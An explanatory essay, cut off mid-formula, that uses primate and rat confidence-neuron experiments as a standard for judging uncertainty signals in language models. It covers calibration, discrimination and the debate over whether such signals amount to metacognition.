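# Confidence neurons in primates as a standard for judging uncertainty signals in language models

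## What a confidence signal is, in brains and in language models

Decision confidence is a system's estimate of the probability that its own choice is correct. Neuroscientists have found cells in the brains of monkeys and rats whose activity predicts whether the animal has just chosen correctly. The animals act on such information by betting on only some of their choices, or by waiting longer for a reward they have probably earned. In the past few years, researchers have reported similar signals in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People often describe this finding as a model knowing how sure it is. The animal work is a useful standard for judging that claim, partly because nobody can ask a monkey how sure it feels, so experimenters had to work out what else would count as evidence.

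### The same trial for a monkey and a model

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, had two monkeys watch a patch of moving dots. Some of the dots drifted together in one of two directions, such as left or right, and the rest moved at random. The dots vanished after at most nine tenths of a second, and the monkey waited for a signal before looking at one of two targets, one for each direction. It earned a drink only if it looked at the correct target. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait, and looking at it always earned about 80% of the drink. On those trials, the monkey could bet on its judgement of the dots or take the smaller, certain reward. Psychologists call this arrangement a post-decision wager.

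A language model can face a similar situation. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model being asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with four numbered answers: Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The paper's key marks Michael Sugeno as correct. The instructions also allowed a fifth reply, equivalent to "I don't know", when no answer looked clearly correct.

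The two tasks match only loosely. The sure target appeared at least half a second after the dots had gone, and the monkey could not predict whether it would appear, so it had to judge the direction on every trial. The model is offered the fifth reply from the start. Kumaran and colleagues got round this by first asking the same questions without the fifth reply and measuring confidence in that round. The monkey also gets less to drink if it bets badly, while the model has only an instruction to be careful.

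The monkey and the model both decline to answer on some trials. That alone is little evidence of a confidence signal, since a system could decline at random or decline whatever looks long and obscure. We still need to decide which properties of the monkey's signal a model's signal must share for the two to count as the same kind of state.

### Evidence, choice and confidence

Shadlen and Kiani (2013) define a decision as a commitment to a proposition or a plan of action. The choice is what the system commits to, here a direction or an option number. Evidence is anything that bears on which option is right. Here it is either the moment-to-moment motion of the dots or the words of a question and what the model learned in training.

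Evidence is usually noisy, so it helps to add up many samples. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe the standard model, in which a system keeps an internal running total of the evidence for one answer over another. The total moves up or down as samples come in, and the system commits once the total reaches a set level. This total is called the decision variable, and its sign determines the choice.

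Its size can supply the confidence. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set this out for the simplest case. Let the true direction d be −1 for left or +1 for right, with both equally likely, and let the decision variable X follow a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation σ. The observer answers "right" when X is above zero. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the answer is correct:

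confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|/σ²))

With σ = 1, a decision variable of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.52, barely above chance, and a decision variable of 1 gives 0.88. This quantity is called statistical decision confidence, and it is the probability an ideal observer would assign to a choice being correct, given the decision variable. It also determines when an animal should bet on its choice. If a correct choice earns one unit of drink, an error earns nothing and the sure target earns 0.8 units, an animal trying to get the most drink should take the sure target whenever its confidence is below 0.8.

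### Confidence, uncertainty and difficulty

Difficulty and uncertainty about the world both tend to vary with confidence and are easy to mistake for it. Difficulty is a property of the item. Kumaran and colleagues measured it by asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each question twenty times with the answer options shuffled, and taking the share of correct answers. Uncertainty about the world is how widely a system's belief is spread over the possible states of the world, regardless of what the system then chooses.

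Confidence in a choice can vary separately from the difficulty of the item and from uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model gets a question right in 18 runs out of 20, so the item is easy. On one run, with the answers in an unlucky order, it gives option 1 a probability of 0.52 and option 2 a probability of 0.48, and picks option 1. Its confidence is only 0.52, even though the item is easy. On another run, it gives option 1 a probability of 0.52 and each of the other three options 0.16. Its confidence is the same, but its uncertainty is greater because the remaining probability is spread over three options instead of one. If some slip had made the model output option 2 on the first run, its uncertainty about the answer would have been the same, but the confidence that choice deserved would have been 0.48.

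The distinction matters because a system could use difficulty alone to decide when to opt out. It could learn that it tends to be wrong about weak motion, or about minor awards, and opt out of those cases without assessing the particular choice it had made. Kiani and Shadlen could argue against this for their monkeys because, even among trials that repeated an identical pattern of dots, the animals were more accurate when they had turned down the sure target than when it had not been offered. Since the stimulus was the same, some of the information must have come from variation inside the animal.

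### Neurons

Neurons send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Many cells in the visual and eye-movement areas respond only to things in one region of the visual field, called the cell's response field, or to a plan to look there.

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the monkey's parietal cortex, build up activity as a choice forms. Kiani and Shadlen placed one direction target inside the recorded neuron's response field and the other on the opposite side of the screen. Firing rose as the monkey came to favour the target inside the field and fell as it came to favour the other, as a decision variable should. On trials where the monkey later took the sure target, the rate had settled at an intermediate level. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025)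 reports newer recordings in which LIP neurons of this type carried information about whether the choice was correct shortly before the monkey reported that choice.

The best-known confidence neurons in orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region that researchers link to expected outcomes, come from rats, not primates. The rats had to tell odours apart. Yeung and Summerfield recount that, after a rat chose but before it learned the outcome, the neurons fired at different rates for correct choices and errors, even when the odours were equally hard to tell apart.

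### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model, and each layer recalculates every list using the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers at each layer and token are the model's internal activations, its closest equivalent to firing rates. Anyone who has the model's files can read all the activations at once, whereas a physiologist can record only a small sample of cells. Outsiders may get no activations at all from a model that its owner keeps private, so Kumaran and colleagues used GPT-4o for most of their analyses but turned to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with public files, to intervene on the activations.

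After the last layer the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that option i with logit zᵢ gets

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

If the tokens "1" to "4" have logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, and every other token has negligible probability, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The model then outputs the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass.

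When there are only two candidate answers, softmax gives the chosen one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the answer-logit difference, the gap between the two raw scores. This is the ideal observer's curve from above, with Δ in place of 2|X|/σ². The matching formulas give a reason to treat the answer-logit difference as the model's counterpart to a decision variable, but the match is only formal. The observer's formula yields true probabilities because we assume σ is the real noise in the evidence, while nothing in the softmax formula ties the result to how often the model is right.

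A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, which is called verbal confidence. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, class it as explicit, in contrast to the implicit confidence that a researcher infers from token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues measured verbal confidence in a separate forward pass. They showed the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and had it pick one of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In their data, the correlation between verbal and implicit confidence was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

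### Discrimination and calibration

A benchmark that counts right answers doesn't measure the quality of a model's confidence signal. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) observes that a model claiming 100% confidence in everything gets the same score on such a benchmark as an equally accurate model that can indicate which of its answers to trust. Judging a confidence signal requires two further measures, and a signal can do very well on one but fail the other.

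Discrimination is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of success. If a signal is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers given at 75% confidence are right. Researchers measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

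In a set of ten answers, six are right and four are wrong. One signal gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.95. The right answer has the higher confidence in all 24 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 1. But all ten answers fall in the top confidence band, with an average confidence of 0.97 and an accuracy of 0.60, so the calibration error is about 0.37. A doctor relying on the stated numbers would be badly misled. Another signal gives all ten answers 0.60, so its calibration error is zero. But every pair is a tie, and ties count half, so AUROC is 0.5 and the signal is useless for picking out the mistakes.

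Real models can show a milder form of the first pattern. On a multiple-choice test that Steyvers and Peters describe, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, had an AUROC of 0.778 and was overconfident.

Poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one constant before softmax, and a constant of 2 turns the 0.81 in the earlier example into 0.55 without changing which answer comes out on top. For GPT-4o, the constant that minimised calibration error was 4.1, which indicates how overconfident the raw scores were. Kumaran and colleagues add that temperature scaling doesn't change AUROC because it preserves the order of the confidence values. This is strictly true only with two options, since with four a change of temperature can swap the order of two questions, though the overall ranking usually changes little. Temperature scaling cannot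 make the signal that gives 0.60 to everything separate right answers from wrong ones, so discrimination is the better first test of whether a model has any information about its own mistakes. AUROC values should be compared with care, because they can shift with how well the system does the task. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, review measures from psychology that try to correct for this.

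### Monitoring and control

Having a confidence signal is different from using it. Psychologists discuss both as parts of metacognition, the capacity to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognitive processes into an object level and a meta level above it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control is the meta level's influence on the object level. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, illustrates this with a student preparing for an exam. Reading the chapter and trying to memorise it happen at the object level. Noticing that a section has not been learned is monitoring, and rereading it is control.

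In the dot experiment, LIP activity that varies with the chance of being right is evidence of monitoring, and choosing the sure target because of that activity would be control. In a language model, a confidence signal with an AUROC above 0.5 is evidence of monitoring, and refusing to answer because of that signal would be control. Researchers need to test for control separately, because a model may keep answering even when a number extracted from its activations predicts its errors. Liu and colleagues report that such predictive information often fails to change what models do. They also find that metacognition has no agreed definition for language models, and that the word is often used loosely for any case in which a model revises its output after a prompt to reflect.

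Researchers also disagree about where confidence comes from, in both brains and models. On the first-order account, the signal that produces the choice also determines confidence. With two options, confidence then cannot fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other option would have changed the choice. On the second-order account, a further process evaluates the choice and may use other information, including which action the system took. Confidence can then fall below 0.5, which allows the system to register an error it has already made.

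The softmax probability of a model's top answer has the same kind of floor, at 0.5 with two options and 0.25 with four. Verbal confidence has no such floor, because the model receives its earlier answer as input and can rate it "No chance". Kumaran and colleagues regard this evaluation of one's own previous output as a structural hallmark of second-order processing. The second pass can draw on information beyond the preference that produced the answer, but it could also just reproduce that preference, so whether it uses other information has to be tested.

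## The recordings in monkeys and rats, and the properties they found

Much of the standard for judging a confidence signal comes from two experiments, one on monkeys by Kiani and Shadlen and one on rats by Adam Kepecs and colleagues (2008). Both teams recorded single neurons after the animal took in the evidence but before it learned whether it would get a reward. The monkeys showed their confidence by betting and the rats by waiting, which affects which properties each experiment can provide evidence for.

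### How the monkeys bet

Kiani and Shadlen varied the difficulty of the dot task by changing the share of dots that drifted together, from none to about half, and how long the dots were shown, from 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. The monkey then had to keep looking at a central point for another 1.2 to 1.8 seconds, until the point disappeared and the monkey could look at a target. On the half of trials that included a bet, the sure target appeared 0.5 to 0.75 seconds into this delay. If the monkey chose the wrong direction, it got no drink and a short time-out.

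The experimenters adjusted the size of the sure drink, which averaged 0.79 of a full one, to encourage the monkeys to opt out often enough that trials of both kinds could be compared. The overall rate of opting out is therefore a poor measure of how cautious the monkeys were. Their choice of which trials to opt out of is more informative, and the two monkeys completed enough trials to examine it closely (150,558 over 200 sessions).

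The monkeys took the sure target more often when the motion was weak or brief, and they also made more errors on those trials. Difficulty alone could explain both results, but not why, at almost every motion strength and viewing time, the monkeys were more accurate after turning down the sure target than when it never appeared.

Kiani and Shadlen estimated the size of this gain with a statistical model of the log odds of a correct choice, which is the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Turning down the sure target added 0.12 to the log odds, plus 1.28 times the share of dots moving together. (Viewing time also affected the gain for displays shorter than 0.3 seconds, but the calculations here leave it out.) When a quarter of the dots move together, the gain is 0.12 + 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.44, which would raise an accuracy of 80% to about 86%. When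 only 3.2% move together, the gain is about 0.16, which would raise an accuracy of 55% to about 59%. So the monkeys had some information about which choices were wrong, but it was far from complete.

The same advantage appeared in the replays of identical dots, which made up half of the trials at each motion strength in 114 of the sessions. Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen conclude in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision* that the animals were assessing how reliable their internal evidence was. They argue that neither sorting trials by difficulty nor noticing an occasional lapse of attention would be enough to explain the result.

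### What LIP neurons did before the bet

Kiani and Shadlen based their finding of intermediate firing before a sure bet on 70 LIP neurons, each with one of the direction targets in its response field. They compared firing rates in the last 0.2 seconds before the sure target appeared. When the dots moved towards the target in the response field, the neurons fired less before a sure bet than before a choice of that target. The difference averaged 0.20 times the neuron's baseline firing rate, measured just before the dots appeared. When the dots moved the other way, the neurons fired more before a sure bet than before a choice of the opposite target, by 0.18 on the same scale.

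An intermediate average does not guarantee intermediate firing on any single trial. A neuron might fire 40 spikes per second when the monkey favours one direction and 20 when it favours the other. If the monkey took the sure target equally often in both states, the neuron's average on those trials would be 30, though it never fired at that rate. The monkey would have firmly decided on a direction every time and opted out for some unrelated reason. But a mixture of 40s and 20s would vary a lot from trial to trial. Kiani and Shadlen found significantly less variation than such a mixture would produce, which supports the view that the neurons fired at intermediate rates on single trials.

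They then asked whether a neuron's firing on one trial predicted the bet on that trial. The further the rate was from the intermediate level, in either direction, the less likely the monkey was to take the sure target. Stronger motion could both push the rate away from that level and make the monkey less likely to take the sure target, so they subtracted each neuron's average response to each motion strength and direction. The leftover fluctuations still predicted the bet, even on trials that replayed identical dots. The effect of any one neuron was small, as we would expect if a large population of neurons governs the bet. Across the range of firing rates they plotted, the chance of taking the sure target changed by no more than about eight percentage points.

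Attention could also explain the result, because LIP neurons also respond to places that an animal is attending to or planning to look at. A monkey that felt unsure might have started attending to the place where the sure target usually appeared. To check this, the experimenters recorded from 19 more neurons with that place in the response field. These neurons showed no significant change in firing while the dots were moving or during the delay before the target appeared, and their activity did not predict the bet until the target was on the screen. The monkeys therefore do not seem to have treated the task as a choice among three targets from the start.

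It is harder to tell whether the neurons were signalling the drink that the monkey expected. Stronger motion made the monkeys more accurate and so raised the reward they could expect. Yet when the monkeys turned down the sure target, firing just before it appeared hardly changed with motion strength, which Kiani and Shadlen take as evidence against an expected-reward signal. The same result makes it hard to treat the firing rate alone as a measure of confidence, since confidence should also rise with motion strength. Kiani and Shadlen's explanation of the result depends on how long the evidence took to build up.

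### Why time matters as well as evidence

Yeung and Summerfield point out an awkward consequence of reading confidence from the running total of evidence alone. In the standard model, the total is the same every time the system commits, so every choice would come with the same confidence. Kiani and Shadlen avoid this by having confidence depend on both the total and the time it took to reach it. In their model, if v is the total after time t and C is the strength of the motion, the log odds that the motion was rightward are

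log odds = log [ Σ p(v, t | right, C) p(C) / Σ p(v, t | left, C) p(C) ]

where the sums run over all the motion strengths that the experiment used. The sums are needed because the monkey does not know in advance how strong the motion will be.

In a simplified example, motion is either weak or strong, with equal probability. Weak motion pushes the total towards the correct side by an average of 1 unit per second, and strong motion pushes it by 4. The total also varies because of random noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 unit over one second. If the total reaches +0.6 after 0.2 seconds, strong motion is a likely explanation and the probability that the dots are moving right is 0.88. If it takes 0.8 seconds to reach +0.6, the motion is almost certainly weak and the probability is 0.77. If the sure target gives 0.8 of the full drink, a monkey trying to get the most to drink should bet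 on its choice in the first case and take the sure target in the second, even though the total is the same in both.

The full model has only three adjustable numbers: how strongly motion drives the total, the level at which the monkey commits, and the log odds below which it opts out. Kiani and Shadlen set these numbers using the monkeys' accuracy when there was no sure target and how often they chose the sure target when there was one. The model then predicted how accurate the monkeys would be after turning the sure target down, and accounted for 95% of the variation in the grouped data. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit would be, because those accuracy figures were not used to set the three numbers.

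Kiani and Shadlen conclude that the neurons that form the choice also provide the information for confidence, so confidence does not require a separate process that monitors the decision. Their data fit this first-order account well but do not rule out a contribution from elsewhere. The model matched the neurons only approximately, and Kiani and Shadlen suggest that neurons they did not record also help to estimate confidence.

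The timing of the neural activity raises another doubt. How fast firing rose during the motion and how high it was during the delay each helped predict the bet, even after accounting for the other. Yeung and Summerfield infer that the bet may not rely only on information from when the dots were visible. They also note that people sometimes change their minds just after committing to a choice, so at least some judgements must use processing that continues past that point. LIP may be poorly suited to supporting much later judgements, because its activity drops sharply once the monkey moves its eyes.

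### How the rats waited

Kepecs and colleagues gave rats a mixture of two odours and trained them to go left or right according to which odour was stronger. A mixture of 90% of one odour and 10% of the other would be easy to sort, while one of 55% and 45% would be hard because it is close to the boundary between the two categories. In *Neural representation of behavioral outcomes in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Mainen and Kepecs (2009) stress that the outcome involved no chance, because the rat's choice fully determined whether it would get a reward. A rat that was unsure about its reward was therefore unsure whether it had sorted the odours correctly.

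The experimenters recorded neurons in orbitofrontal cortex while the rat waited for the outcome of its choice. In about a third of the neurons, firing during this wait followed the pattern that models of confidence predict. Mainen and Kepecs describe two classes of neuron, one that fired more as the rat's uncertainty grew and one that fired less. A decoder could estimate uncertainty from either class, provided it treated higher firing as a sign of more uncertainty in the first and less in the second.

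Kepecs and colleagues found that the outcomes of past trials could not explain the firing they had recorded, so the firing must have depended on information from the current decision. They needed to rule out past outcomes because rats can also predict rewards from experience. A rat that has won several times in a row might expect to win again, and neurons that tracked its recent success would seem to predict the outcome of its next choice, even though recent success is a poor guide to whether the rat has misjudged the odour it has just smelled.

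That information could come from a fairly simple calculation. Yeung and Summerfield describe a model the experimenters used, in which evidence for each answer builds up in a separate tally and the first tally to reach a set level determines the choice. Confidence is the difference between the two tallies at that moment. If the set level is 10 and the tally for "left" reaches it when the tally for "right" is at 9, the rat should be unsure, but if "right" is only at 3, the rat should be confident. Unlike the single running total in the monkey model, this difference can vary from trial to trial, even though the winning tally always finishes at the same level.

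The rats also acted on this kind of information. When the experimenters delayed the reward, the rats waited longer for it if they were more likely to have chosen correctly. *Decision making, errors, and confidence in the brain* (Rolls, Grabenhorst and Deco, 2010) also cites the 2008 experiment for the finding that the rats were more likely to abandon a trial after a wrong choice. Waiting is a bet because the rat gives up time it could use for another attempt and gets the reward only if it chose correctly.

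Waiting has an advantage over the monkeys' bet for studying errors. The rat makes its choice and then waits, so the experimenter learns both what it chose and how confident it was. On each trial, a monkey either picks a direction or takes the sure target. When it takes the sure target, the experimenter can't tell directly which direction it had decided on or whether it was wrong. The rat experiment could therefore test for the folded X, the pattern in which confidence rises with the strength of the evidence when the choice is correct and falls with it when the choice is wrong.

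### Why confidence is easy to mistake for value or risk

These orbitofrontal neurons were in rats. In the laboratory's announcement, published by Medical Xpress (2008), Kepecs suggested that animals throughout the animal kingdom probably estimate confidence as part of making decisions. The rats' behaviour makes that idea more plausible, but recordings from one area in one species cannot establish it or show that the same area does the same job in monkeys.

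Researchers have studied monkey orbitofrontal cortex extensively, often by offering animals different rewards. In one experiment that Mainen and Kepecs review, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had monkeys choose between different kinds and amounts of juice. Some neurons fired according to how much the animal preferred one option to the other. Others tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, and others responded to the type of juice regardless of the amount. Kennerley and colleagues separately varied the size of a reward, its probability and the effort needed to get it, and found single neurons that responded to one, two or all three of these factors. Both experiments varied what the monkey stood to gain, not how hard it was to identify the right answer, so they are evidence about value rather than decision confidence.

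Confidence and expected value are easy to confuse because the expected value of a choice is the size of the reward multiplied by the probability of getting it. If every correct choice earns the same reward, the two rise and fall together, and a neuron that signals value can't be told apart from one that signals confidence. Varying the size of the reward separates them. A choice with a confidence of 0.9 and a reward of 1 unit has the same expected value, 0.9, as a choice with a confidence of 0.6 and a reward of 1.5 units. A value neuron should fire at the same rate for both choices, while a confidence neuron's rate should differ between them. In 2009 Mainen and Kepecs still considered it an open question whether the confidence neurons in rats also responded to other aspects of value.

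Behaviour offers some evidence that rats can distinguish confidence from expected reward. In *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence*, Costa (2014) offered rats a bigger reward on one side for a block of trials. The rats chose that side more often, but they did not wait longer for the bigger reward than for the smaller one. If waiting had reflected only how much they expected to gain, they should have waited longer for the bigger reward.

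Risk can also be confused with decision uncertainty. Costa uses "risk" for uncertainty about outcomes that an experimenter measures over many trials, as when a lever delivers a reward half the time. Decision uncertainty is an estimate about a single trial, based on the evidence in that trial. For a reward that either comes or doesn't, a common measure of risk is the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of reward. This is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, so risk falls as confidence rises over that range. A neuron that fires more when a rat is less confident could therefore be signalling risk. Trials with probabilities below 0.5 would distinguish the two signals, because risk and confidence fall together there, and a reward with a probability of 0.1 is exactly as risky as one with a probability of 0.9. But on a first-order account, confidence in a choice between two options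 never goes below 0.5, so an ordinary two-choice task may not include such trials.

*Non reward neural mechanisms in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Rolls and Deco, 2016) discusses primate orbitofrontal neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. Their response may well depend on how confident the animal was, but it comes after the animal has learned the result, so it is not a prediction that the choice was right.

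### Six properties of a confidence signal

The animal experiments suggest six properties to look for in any system that people describe as knowing how sure it is. The evidence for each property comes from different recordings.

1. The signal predicts whether a choice is correct, trial by trial, among choices of equal difficulty. The rat orbitofrontal neurons meet this requirement directly. Kiani and Shadlen linked LIP activity to the monkey's bet, and the bet to its accuracy. The newer LIP recordings by Zylberberg and Shadlen supply the direct link between firing and accuracy.

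2. The signal follows the folded X, including the fall in confidence on errors as the evidence gets stronger. The support comes from the rat orbitofrontal recordings, because the monkeys' bet hid the choices on which they opted out.

3. The signal is separable from the choice, so that one can change without the other. Costa found that silencing rat orbitofrontal cortex with a drug weakened the link between waiting time and accuracy but left the choices as accurate as before. In LIP, by contrast, Kiani and Shadlen found the choice and the confidence in the same neurons.

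4. The signal generalises across tasks. Masset, Ott and colleagues found single neurons in rat orbitofrontal cortex that encoded confidence in the same way whether the rat was judging smells or sounds.

5. The signal controls behaviour. LIP activity predicted the monkeys' bets, and orbitofrontal activity in the later rat recordings predicted how long the animals would wait. Prediction alone does not establish control, so Costa's silencing experiment is the stronger evidence here.

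6. The system uses the signal to learn. Masset and colleagues report that the activity of their neurons also predicted how rats changed their choices from one trial to the next, although this too is a correlation.

None of these experiments shows one population of neurons with all six properties. Rat orbitofrontal cortex comes closest, but only if we combine results from different experiments. The neurons that Masset and colleagues recorded encoded confidence across two senses and predicted both waiting and later choices, but this does not prove that they caused either. Costa changed the rats' waiting, but the drug acted on the whole area, so its effect cannot be assigned to the confidence neurons. A language model could therefore lack one of the six properties and still match the animal evidence, depending on which property was missing and whether the claim about the model required it.

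## Deciding what would make a confidence signal metacognitive

The claim that a model "knows how sure it is" can mean that a signal inside the model predicts its errors, or that the model has a state that is about its own thinking. The six properties from the animal work mostly bear on the first claim. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for years about what would establish the second in monkeys, rats and small children. A judge needs to pick a standard before testing, because a model that declines exactly the questions it would get wrong meets some of their standards and fails others.

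### Being about a mental state

Peter Carruthers holds the strictest view of the animal evidence. In *Monitoring without metacognition* (2004), he proposed that animals respond to uncertainty by thinking, rather than by learned reactions to a stimulus, but that all of this thinking is about the world.

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, start from the usual definition of metacognition in human psychology, which is cognition about cognition. A process doesn't qualify just because it controls another process; attention controls perception but isn't considered metacognitive. The thought "I am uncertain whether the left-hand line is longer" would count because it is about the thinker, whereas "the left-hand line is longer" is about a line. An animal has to represent its own state somehow, but it doesn't need a concept of uncertainty to do so. A walker who sees a bear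 as a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about a bear without recognising it as one, and an animal might represent its own state in a similar way.

Carruthers and Williams explain opting out without assuming that the animal represents its own mind. An animal imagines each available action and what is likely to follow. If two lines are almost equal, pressing either key seems likely to end in a dull time-out, so the opt-out key looks better. Carruthers explains in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that the bad feeling is directed at the action. A monkey in the dot task could expect a drink from the left target with a probability of 0.6, compare that with a sure target that always gives 0.8 of a drink, and choose the sure target. It would have represented targets and drinks, but nothing about its own mind.

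Capuchin monkeys made little use of the opt-out key when a task had two options, which researchers had taken as a sign that they lacked metacognition. Carruthers and Ritchie suggested that capuchins guessed instead because they mind risk less and a guess was right half the time. When Beran and colleagues gave them six options, so that a guess was right less than a fifth of the time, the capuchins began to opt out adaptively. This result fits Carruthers and Ritchie's explanation, but a metacognitive animal that tolerated risk would behave the same way.

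An experiment on people is more informative. Carruthers predicted in *Two Concepts of Metacognition* that people who have trouble representing mental states would still opt out well but judge their own uncertainty badly. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues later tested autistic adults and a matched comparison group on an opt-out task modelled on the animal ones and on a task requiring explicit confidence judgements. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups. The autistic adults opted out as well as the comparison group but were worse at judging their confidence. Participants who were better at inferring other people's mental states also gave better confidence judgements, but did not opt out any better.

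Carruthers and Williams concede that people could have two separate kinds of metacognition, though they see little reason to believe it. Either way, being good at opting out doesn't show that a person or a model is good at explicit judgement. Kumaran and colleagues found a modest correlation between verbal and implicit confidence, but they compared questions within one model, where both measures could simply follow difficulty. Nicholson and colleagues compared people, so the two findings don't address the same issue.

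*Some Worries About the Probability Account of the Feelings of (Un)Certainty* (2025) objects to the strict view, arguing that people's feelings of certainty vary in ways that their probability estimates do not, so the estimates cannot fully explain the feelings. This argument is about humans who can reflect on themselves, so it does little to support the case for metacognition in monkeys.

Carruthers calls a state "first-order" if it is about the world, whereas in the first-order account of confidence the term means that confidence and choice share a signal. A signal could therefore come from a separate process, fitting the second-order account, and still fail Carruthers's test because it is only about the world.

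### Monitoring without a concept of mind

Proust (2019), in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition*, thinks the strict view settles the question by definition. She defines metacognition by its function, as the abilities used to monitor and control one's own cognitive activity, meaning activity with an informational goal, such as remembering or telling two things apart. Conceptual metacognition uses beliefs about oneself and one's abilities, while procedural metacognition doesn't require a concept of mind.

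Procedural metacognition relies on cues about how a mental process went. Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia may find that "Canberra" comes slowly and that "Sydney" also comes to mind. The delay and the rival answer produce a feeling of doubt, so the person checks a map. These cues are facts about the act of remembering, and they can guide what the person does next even if the person never thinks "I am uncertain".

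Proust finds support in children who cannot yet describe their own minds. Paulus and colleagues taught children aged about three and a half to pair animals with objects, then tested them and showed them a confidence scale of five smiley faces. The children's explicit confidence ratings did not differ between pairs they had remembered and pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the high-confidence faces when they had answered correctly. Goupil and Kouider tested infants of 12 and 18 months, who pointed to the box where they thought a toy was and then searched it. The toy was hidden out of reach, so the experimenters could time how long each infant kept trying to get it. Persistence depended on whether the infant had pointed to the right box and on how long ago the toy had been hidden.

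Proust thinks this rules out the idea that infants persist simply because a memory is strong, since she takes that idea to predict an effect of delay alone. Her argument seems insufficient, because two memories of the same age can differ in strength, and a stronger one would make an infant both more accurate and more persistent.

Carruthers mainly objects that Proust's notion of metacognition is too broad. The brain predicts and corrects its own movements, and few people would call that metacognition. Proust answers that metacognition belongs to the whole agent and applies to cognitive activities. The cues also produce conscious feelings that the agent can act on or ignore, whereas motor corrections happen automatically. This meets the objection but makes the standard harder to apply to a language model, because researchers have no agreed way to test whether a model feels anything. They can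 test only whether it uses a signal flexibly, weighing it against the consequences of an error.

Proust and Carruthers are closer than their terminology suggests. Both hold that feelings of uncertainty do not represent mental states. They disagree about whether such a feeling tracks how well the thinking went or how likely a reward is. Costa's rats did not wait longer for a bigger reward, which is evidence against the idea that waiting tracks the expected amount of reward. This result doesn't rule out a feeling that tracks the probability of reward, which in these tasks has the same value as confidence.

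### What other parts of the system do with the signal

Nicholas Shea accepts that metacognition in the strict sense requires one representation to be about another, but thinks that this can happen in very simple systems. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012), he argues that a signal qualifies if the conditions under which it is correct concern the content of another representation. A 2014 post on the Common Currencies blog illustrates this requirement with a price tag. A remark that the tag came off a dot-matrix printer would not meet the requirement, because it concerns only the representation's form, but a remark that the price is lower than last week would, because it concerns the content.

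Shea's example is the reward prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose an animal expects 0.6 units of juice from pressing a lever and gets 1 unit. The error is +0.4. On Shea's analysis, this signal carries both a description (the stored expectation is 0.4 below the latest reward) and an instruction (raise the expectation in proportion to the error). If the learning system moves a tenth of the way, the new expectation is 0.64. The signal is correct only if it matches the gap between the reward and the stored expectation, so its correctness depends on the content of another representation. The signal can have this content even if the animal has no concept of expectation.

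A confidence signal is harder to classify this way. Suppose a monkey has a confidence signal of 0.6 after deciding that the dots moved right. If other circuits use the signal only to choose between targets, we can describe its content as "choosing the right-hand target will be rewarded with a probability of 0.6", which is about the world. If they also use it to decide whether to revise the judgement about the dots, we have a stronger case that the signal is about that judgement. The firing could be identical in both cases. Anyone applying Shea's standard therefore has to find out how the rest of the system uses the signal, as well as whether the signal predicts errors.

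This standard may be too easy to meet. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* applies similar reasoning to perception. On the predictive-processing theory, each level of the brain predicts the activity below it and receives an error signal in return. The paper concludes that this signal is also a metarepresentation, because it concerns the content of the prediction. If so, metarepresentation happens constantly in ordinary seeing, and finding it in a language model would be much less remarkable than the phrase "knows how sure it is" implies.

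In a later paper, *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea argues that people use an epistemic feeling to sense that a conclusion follows from its premises. He classes this feeling as procedural metacognition and places it between a first-order process and a second-order belief.

### Inferring how well one has done

Fleming and Daw ask how a system would calculate its confidence if it had to treat its own decision process as something to reason about. In their second-order model, one noisy sample of the evidence, X_act, determines the action a, and another, X_conf, is available for judging it. The two samples are usually correlated but not identical. Confidence is the probability that the action matches the true direction d, given the second sample and the action itself:

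confidence = P(a = d | X_conf, a)

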